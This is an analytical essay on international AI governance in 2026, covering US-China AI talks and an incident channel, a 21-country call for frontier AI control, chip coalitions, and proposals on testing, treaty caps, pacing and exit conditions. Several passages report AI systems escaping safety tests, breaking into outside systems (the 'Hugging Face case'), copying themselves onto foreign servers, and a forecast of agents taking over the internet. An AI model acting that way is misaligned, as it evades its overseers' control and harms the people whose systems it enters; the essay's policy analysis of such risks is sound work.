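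The United States and China settled the AI items along with much larger commercial ones. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists a two-month extension of the trade truce, tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and a Chinese promise to buy American coal. Neither government has said that it gave one thing in return for another. Combining the subjects may have made agreement easier, as Poast found for alliances and trade. It may also have helped that the negotiators already knew each other.

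It could also make the AI talks vulnerable to disputes over other issues. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan. The AI talks have survived one such strain so far. Washington announced its rule on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the meeting went ahead. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact seemed intended to make stability more durable.

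The summer's disclosures about AI models breaking into outside systems probably helped produce the incident channel, which addresses that problem. They are a weaker explanation for the dialogue itself, because the two leaders had already opened new channels in May.

In early October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* set out three directions for the November AI talks between China and the United States. It was published by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account of China's state broadcaster that had spoken to people involved in the negotiations. First, the two sides would agree on how to grade AI risks, since they can't coordinate if they disagree about what a major risk is. Second, they would settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Third, they would give more countries a voice. An American interviewee, the California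 state senator Jerry McNerney, thought his state could move first if federal cooperation proved slow.

In the Caixin opinion piece, Gilad Abiri proposes a different next topic, the steps developers must take before they release a system. This is close to what the 21 countries asked for in September.

Some observers have compared the AI channel to the Cold War hotline, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 before deciding what to report through it. They did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The delay did no obvious harm to the hotline, but both governments knew what kind of incident they feared, whereas an AI incident could be anything from a stolen password to a model copying itself onto foreign servers.

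### Twenty-one countries and the models they buy

The Dutch government published "A call for control of frontier AI models" on 22 September 2026, the day before Xi's visit to Washington began. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the signatories included Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada and his counterparts from Australia, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and Spain, as well as Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the European Commission. They cited recent cases in which AI systems had escaped safety tests and gained access to real-world systems without permission.

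They made three requests, addressed to different people.

- Companies should test their models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks. Testing would be mandatory.
- Governments and regional bodies should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region obtain trusted evaluations.
- UN member states should consider a new international body to set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

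The international body would be by far the deepest commitment for a government, and the signatories ask others only to "consider" it. They use "mandatory" only for requirements on companies, most of which are based elsewhere. The burden on the signatories themselves is low. Canada and Germany have AI companies, such as Cohere and Black Forest Labs, but neither country leads in frontier AI. EU law already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Compared with what they would do anyway, the signatories committed to much less than the wording of the call suggests. An American company, however, could lose substantial money if it had to delay a model for an outside examination.

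The call revives the idea of risk thresholds, which the summits had dropped, and adds an organisation that would act on them. The signatories offer nothing in return to the governments of the missing developers, though they could have offered easier access to their markets for models that pass an agreed test.

Smaller groups of states have some leverage as customers. The European Union could refuse to let a company sell an untested model there, and a company that tested a model for Europe would have tested the same model for everyone. An export ban loses its effect when an outsider fills the order, but an outsider that skips a test doesn't undo the tests that others have run. However, a company could release its model at home first and in Europe months later, after much of the harm that a test might have prevented had already occurred. The Netherlands also depends on American suppliers for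 the most advanced AI, which makes a threat to turn them away less believable.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call. It isn't clear how many of them the organisers had asked, so not all six necessarily refused. The cost to domestic AI companies may explain some of the absences, since the United States and China have the leading companies and France has Mistral. It is a poor explanation for Britain's absence. The British government refused to sign the Paris declaration partly because it was too vague, yet it did not sign this much more specific call either.

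Britain may have preferred to act as a go-between. In the same week, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. All six absent powers belong to the G20, so the talks would include the main developers' governments. They would also include Russia and Saudi Arabia, and the group works by consensus. A text that all members could accept would probably start closer to the undefined guardrails of Shenzhen than to mandatory testing.

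### Coalitions without China

At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, on 17 June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the leaders that the United States should lead a coalition on AI that excludes China. *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (PYMNTS, 2026), drawing on CNBC's unnamed sources, reports that Amodei wanted the members to cooperate on access to frontier models, on trade in chips and critical components, and on the risks of cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence operations. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also addressed the leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum that would set accepted testing standards, analyse risks impartially and give governments a place to cooperate.

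The proposal works like a club. Members would accept common rules on chips in return for access to the best models, which outsiders could not easily find elsewhere. Unlike the 21-country call, it offers a reward that the organisers can withhold. It would also suit the companies that proposed it, because it would keep Chinese rivals out of allied markets and give American firms one set of standards to meet.

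The timing was poor because, five days earlier, the order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models had shown the leaders how quickly Washington could withdraw the reward. European and Canadian officials were already trying to reduce their dependence on American technology. Even so, according to CNBC's sources, Carney agreed at the lunch that the United States could play a leading role in setting standards, though he would not comment publicly. Three months later he signed the call, which the United States did not sign. These positions are compatible, since a country can want both American leadership and rules that bind American companies.

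Pax Silica is the closest thing that exists to a coalition regulating a dual-use technology. The United States launched it in December 2025, after China cut supplies of rare earths in response to American tariffs. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Britain and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed early in 2026. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign until the summer of 2026.

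When the Dutch government (2026) announced its decision, it spoke of resilience along the whole supply chain, "from critical raw materials to the finished product". It expected more financing for AI, more high-tech jobs and a stronger trading position, and said that the European Commission and other EU members intended to sign soon. The announcement dealt only with industry and trade, apart from a remark that the challenges of AI are enormous. The Dutch did not accept any new limit on what ASML may sell or any duty to test models.

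Governments seem to have little reason to refuse these terms, except fear of Chinese retaliation or of too close a tie to Washington. A signature is therefore weak evidence of what a member would accept next. The Netherlands was lobbying in Washington against the MATCH Act around the time it joined. Von Stein's study of the climate treaties suggests a risk that a soft first agreement will attract many governments that were never willing to accept a binding one.

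Pax Silica brings together most of the countries that matter for AI hardware, including the United States for chip design, the Netherlands and Japan for chipmaking tools, and South Korea for memory. If these governments wanted to track advanced chips or set conditions on large data centres, they would need few additional members. However, members that joined for investment might reasonably object that they had not signed up for safety rules.

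### Depth, developers and the next step

A rough calculation shows why it matters who takes part. Suppose that American and Chinese companies build 95 percent of frontier models. A testing rule with a depth of 8 that bound only the remaining developers would have an average depth of 0.4 across the industry, while a modest rule with a depth of 1 that bound only the American and Chinese companies would average 0.95. The deeper rule would have the higher average if the 21 governments could apply it to every model sold in their countries, because it could then cover nearly the whole industry. Their call is therefore valuable mainly as a plan for regulating a market, and has very little value as a promise about their own conduct.

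The order of agreements also matters. Trump has said that the priority in the AI race is to beat China, and Bessent argued after Shenzhen that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. While they hold these views, a testing rule that delays American releases but not Chinese ones will seem to them to favour China, however many allies endorse it. If China accepted comparable tests, Washington would lose its main objection. That favours starting with the two main developers, although under the models of membership the keenest states would write the rules. The 21 governments could still help by working out what a good test involves and which incidents should be reported, so that Washington and Beijing had something ready to adopt.

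None of the three groups has made enough demands to cause fatigue, but the Dutch record adds a little to the evidence on it. After years of American requests about chips, the Netherlands joined an American-led group in the summer, published a call for much stricter AI rules in September, and opposed new limits on ASML throughout the year. According to NL Digital Government, a government website, the country's strategy is to depend less on others while seeking international agreements on AI risks. A government that was simply tired of technology controls would probably not have proposed new ones. The Dutch objected to the controls whose costs would fall on ASML, their largest technology company.

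Among the first steps taken so far, the incident channel is the most useful test of a partner's reliability. Outsiders can't see whether an officer really considered a strike before approving it, and a declaration about supply chains is almost impossible to break. But if a Chinese or American model broke into systems in the other country, the victim would often find out and would know whether it had been warned. Watson's models of starting small depend on this kind of discovery. The test works only once the two governments have defined an incident, because until then a side that stays silent can say that the event did not qualify. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and even a short list of reportable incidents would bind them more than another promise of guardrails.

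## Proposals for ordering commitments on frontier AI

If Washington and Beijing agree on what counts as an AI incident, they will still have to decide what to ask of each other next. Researchers, company employees and one chief executive have published proposals. They disagree about whether governments should first test models, limit them or prepare the means to limit them later, and about whether China should join at the beginning or the end.

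### Starting with tests

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions that borrow from the rules on nuclear energy. One is an International AI Agency, which governments would build in five phases:

1. run the first evaluations of frontier models
2. develop the international network of safety institutes
3. develop common safeguards through the AI summits
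4. begin monitoring whether countries comply with them
5. try out audits and inspections of data centres

Domestic rules would tighten alongside the agency. A company would first notify its government of a large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually need approval. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs). Belfield expects this threshold to rise over time so that it affects only a few systems.

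Countries that take part get access to advanced AI chips. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without agency-certified rules could not import them. The fourth institution, a joint project of the United States and its allies, would train the largest models and would seek agreements with adversaries only in its last phase. Belfield thinks governments can enforce all this because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

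Testing is an easy first step. Like the trial orders that Rauch and Watson describe, it shows whether a partner can do the work, but little about whether it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

Governments took the first two steps but stalled at the third, because the summits stopped covering risk thresholds after Seoul. In January 2025 President Trump also revoked the executive order that Belfield expected American rules to build on. Testing recovered in 2026 with the Commerce Department's new agreements. Belfield wrote that existing structures would create "their own internal incentives and pressures for closing loopholes", and that the path might take decades. Two years is too short to refute that, but so far the early steps have not led governments to take the later ones.

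The chip reward has fared worse. The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which offered allies a similar reward, and later let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a share of the revenue, without announcing any safety conditions. Chip access can't hold a coalition together if the lead state sells it to outsiders for something other than safety commitments.

### Starting with limits

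Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want governments to stop AI development well before it becomes dangerous. Their draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears superintelligence would lead to human extinction if companies built it with anything like today's methods.

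The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of Belfield's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Some models released in 2025 would have exceeded the limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though people could keep using existing models. Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and allow groups of more than 16 H100s only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

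A cap on computing power is not enough, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by about two thirds each year. If that continued, a run at the cap three years from now could match one that would take 27 times as much computation today. The draft therefore also bans research towards superintelligence, with interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services used to detect breaches. This is a much bigger commitment for a government than an export ban, since it restricts what the country's own scientists may study.

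Belfield would start with American allies, whereas Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless the two countries enforced it worldwide. They expect that the two powers together could bring in nearly everyone else.

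The United States and China would also be the first members of the council that runs the agreement, because fewer governments can change the rules more quickly. Any member could request a surprise inspection, and the inspected state would have to admit the team within 24 hours. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so either founder could apparently block one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, requires a three-quarters majority of its council to stop an inspection. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by letting each of the two countries run its own checks, using everything the agreement's technical body learns.

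As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb facilities where someone was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not the host country had signed. That would make staying out of the agreement much worse, but it might discourage some governments from signing, because the agreement would license attacks on their territory.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their full proposal does not exist, so they add a staged version that starts with confidence-building and transparency measures and moves to more demanding steps as support grows. They argue that arms control has usually developed this way and that governments could start now. The history is more mixed, since the Biological Weapons Convention never acquired inspectors and the negotiators on chemical weapons insisted on them from the start.

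The staged route also conflicts with the draft's own argument for acting quickly. Scher and colleagues write that once a company has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments will have to control the use of models as well as their training. Chips will also have spread further and become harder to trace. The final demand therefore grows during the early stages. A partner that would accept a training cap today might refuse a cap plus controls on use three years later, and outsiders could mistake the refusal for fatigue.

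In the draft, Scher and colleagues keep the chips so that people can still use current AI safely. This choice fits Lockwood and Thomas's model well. Members that can resume training can punish a cheat, and in the model, patient players with that power can accept deep limits at once. The drawback is that the cheat can resume just as quickly. If the chips were destroyed, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others more time to react.

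### Building the tools first

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 people have signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI development. Their reason is that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no means of slowing down together. They do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

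This work would require few governments to give up anything, so it is an easy first request. It may also save time later. The nuclear suppliers finished their dual-use controls in about a year, partly because they already knew the problem well. However, the protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention failed despite years of preparation, because the United States objected to the inspections themselves.

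The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics accused the signatories of trying to capture their regulators, being naive about China and asking Washington to stop work that their own companies could stop. The last criticism does not account for the dilemma described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), in which a company that stops alone loses ground to rivals that carry on. But the employees could still ask their companies to help build the tools. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that laboratories should start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

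The statement does not specify the tools. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack things its supporters do not want and supporters promise benefits that might never come. He expects governments to try pacing soon and warns that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence and signed the statement, also warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

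### Starting with one's own restraint

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed, and two months later he proposed his own order in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, outside evaluators would get nearly the same access to a company as its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes that difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei adds that the steps need not happen strictly in this order.

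Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. Putting verification before limits makes sense because a company that slows down later will need to prove it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic had already said a pause would require the leading laboratories to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. About two weeks after the essay, six companies accepted outside auditors in the White House accord. The essay may have helped, although the Hugging Face break-in gave the companies an independent reason to accept auditors.

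Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and should not be trusted to set the pace. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This objection holds for voluntary evaluators, though Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly meets it by proposing a law that would make them mandatory.

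In the same November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

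*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, an American research group, that this six-week delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days. The forecasters think this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Amodei and the forecasters can both be right, since the delay may cost a company sales while barely changing how fast the field advances.

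Delaying the use of new models to improve later ones looks more promising. Amodei proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model this way, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Lifland's group projects that a 14-day wait at every step would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay it by about two months. The forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that the choice of what to delay matters more than the length of the delay.

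Martin's work on sanctions suggests that Anthropic's restraint could also persuade others to follow, because it visibly puts the company at a disadvantage. But Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training unilaterally in February 2026, so rivals may doubt that its new commitments will last. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that ad hoc decisions to slow down are not enough and that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing". As a remedy, a report that Fudan University summarised proposes a pause that starts only when laboratories in several countries stop together, similar to the ratification threshold in the Montreal Protocol.

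Lifland would reverse Amodei's order. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. The pause risks part of a small American lead to send a signal that Beijing might not believe. The order is uncertain even within Lifland's group, AI Futures Project. Its plan *AI 2040* puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, while its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting at home may be better in practice.

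### Two tracks at the summits

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford University's Martin School, proposes two tracks to keep the summits focused on frontier AI without excluding most countries. One track would cover the risks and governance of the most capable systems. Countries would qualify for it by criteria such as their AI capabilities, their legal authority over leading developers or their expertise, and the leading companies would join them. In the second track, a wider group would discuss how AI can serve the public. The first group would choose hosts and maintain a multi-year agenda, with a small permanent staff and meetings between summits to check progress on earlier promises.

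The memo appeared a month before the Paris summit abandoned the threshold proposals. With a standing agenda, someone would at least have had to explain why. But France could still have left the thresholds out, because hosts would have kept the final decision on what their summit produced. In July 2026, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues again recommended two tracks in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, and noted that the series still depended on its hosts' priorities and improvised staff.

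The first track would resemble the core group that Downs and his co-authors recommend, but its members would be chosen for their capacity instead of their willingness. That suits frontier AI because a willing group without the main developers would regulate very little. But the most reluctant governments would then help write the rules. After the United States refused even the mild Paris text, an American veto could have made the first track's statements as weak as the New Delhi declaration.

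Separating the tracks could also split a bargain that the ozone agreement kept together. Countries that want access to frontier models but have none of their own may have little to offer once the first group has settled the safety rules. The loss is small today, but it would grow if countries outside the core hosted more of the world's large data centres.

### How a limit ends

A state may refuse a demand because it cannot see when the demand will end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) argues that governments will want a way out of any cap on AI because their views of AI's risks and benefits are likely to change faster than in other fields. Without a way out, they are more likely to break the agreement. The open-ended embargo on Iraq is an example of this danger.

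Scher and colleagues would lift their limits once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and had agreed on reliable methods, and governments had set strong controls on misuse. These conditions are sensible, but two governments could disagree for years about whether they had been met. Finke found that none of the comparable treaties, including START, the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, lists criteria for deciding that its purpose is complete and ending it. The treaties mostly explain how a dissatisfied member may leave.

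Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing a cap by their accuracy and precedent. A condition is accurate if it is met only when the risk has fallen, and it has precedent if states have successfully used something similar.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Easy to verify | Protects sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
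| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |

No condition scores well on everything, so Finke combines several. The cap would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing it, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken so far. A state that saw an outsider start building could therefore be free to respond by the time the outsider finished.

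The plan reverses the order of the ozone agreements, which began with a convention that set no limits. Finke would impose limits first and decide later what conditions would end them, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer. In Fearon's model, a five-year term should also make the first bargain easier to reach, since neither side would be bound for decades.

The hard bargaining would then come in the fifth year. Because an extension needs agreement, a government that wanted to resume could refuse, or demand concessions in return for its consent, as Hungary and Greece have done over the Russia sanctions. Companies could also prepare for the end date, a weakness of fixed terms that Finke acknowledges. A rule that kept the cap in place unless most members voted to lift it would weaken holdouts, much as the snapback mechanism did for the Iran sanctions, but it would also give each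 member less control over its own exit.

### Whether AI will wait for trust

The strongest objection to raising demands gradually is that AI may advance faster than governments learn to trust each other. In the earlier example based on Watson's model, even the quicker tenfold rise in stakes took about eight rounds, or eight years at one summit a year. Even with a cheap substitute, the ozone coalition needed almost three years for its main step.

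Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face case could be able to take over the entire internet. Even if this takes three times as long as he predicted, a coalition that needs several years to reach its first real limit has little room for error.

One proposal is to agree on later steps now and have them take effect when a model passes a set capability threshold. Coalition members would then not have to renegotiate as the technology advances. The EU's oil price cap shows that an automatic rule can break a deadlock but can also move the wrong way when conditions change. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments are slower but let governments judge each change.

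Capability is also harder to measure than a price. Belfield notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, which is why regulators use computing power as a proxy. Lifland's group thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, and prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A government whose leading company was about to cross a threshold would have a strong reason to dispute the test.

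Automatic steps also remove the benefit of starting small. In Watson's models, a player who intends to cheat and expects the stakes to jump cooperates until they do, so members would learn little from years of compliance before the threshold. They would have to rely on inspections instead of each other's records, and inspectors would need access before anyone reached the threshold.

A second reply is to draft the agreement before the event that makes governments want it. Scher and colleagues say that measures must be ready when leaders are mobilised, and Jasjeet Sekhon of Google DeepMind wrote in support of the employees' statement that the tools should exist "before we need them". The Hugging Face case, a recent shock, came before any government had a limit ready to propose, though it helped produce the incident channel, the White House accord and the 21-country call.

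A draft agreement is useful only if the main powers can accept its substance, as the anthrax letters of 2001 showed. The shock must also be the right size. Amodei observed that people could easily dismiss the Hugging Face case because it hurt no one and did little economic damage. A much worse accident would get governments' attention, but if nobody could shut down the system involved, a treaty on training the next one would come too late.
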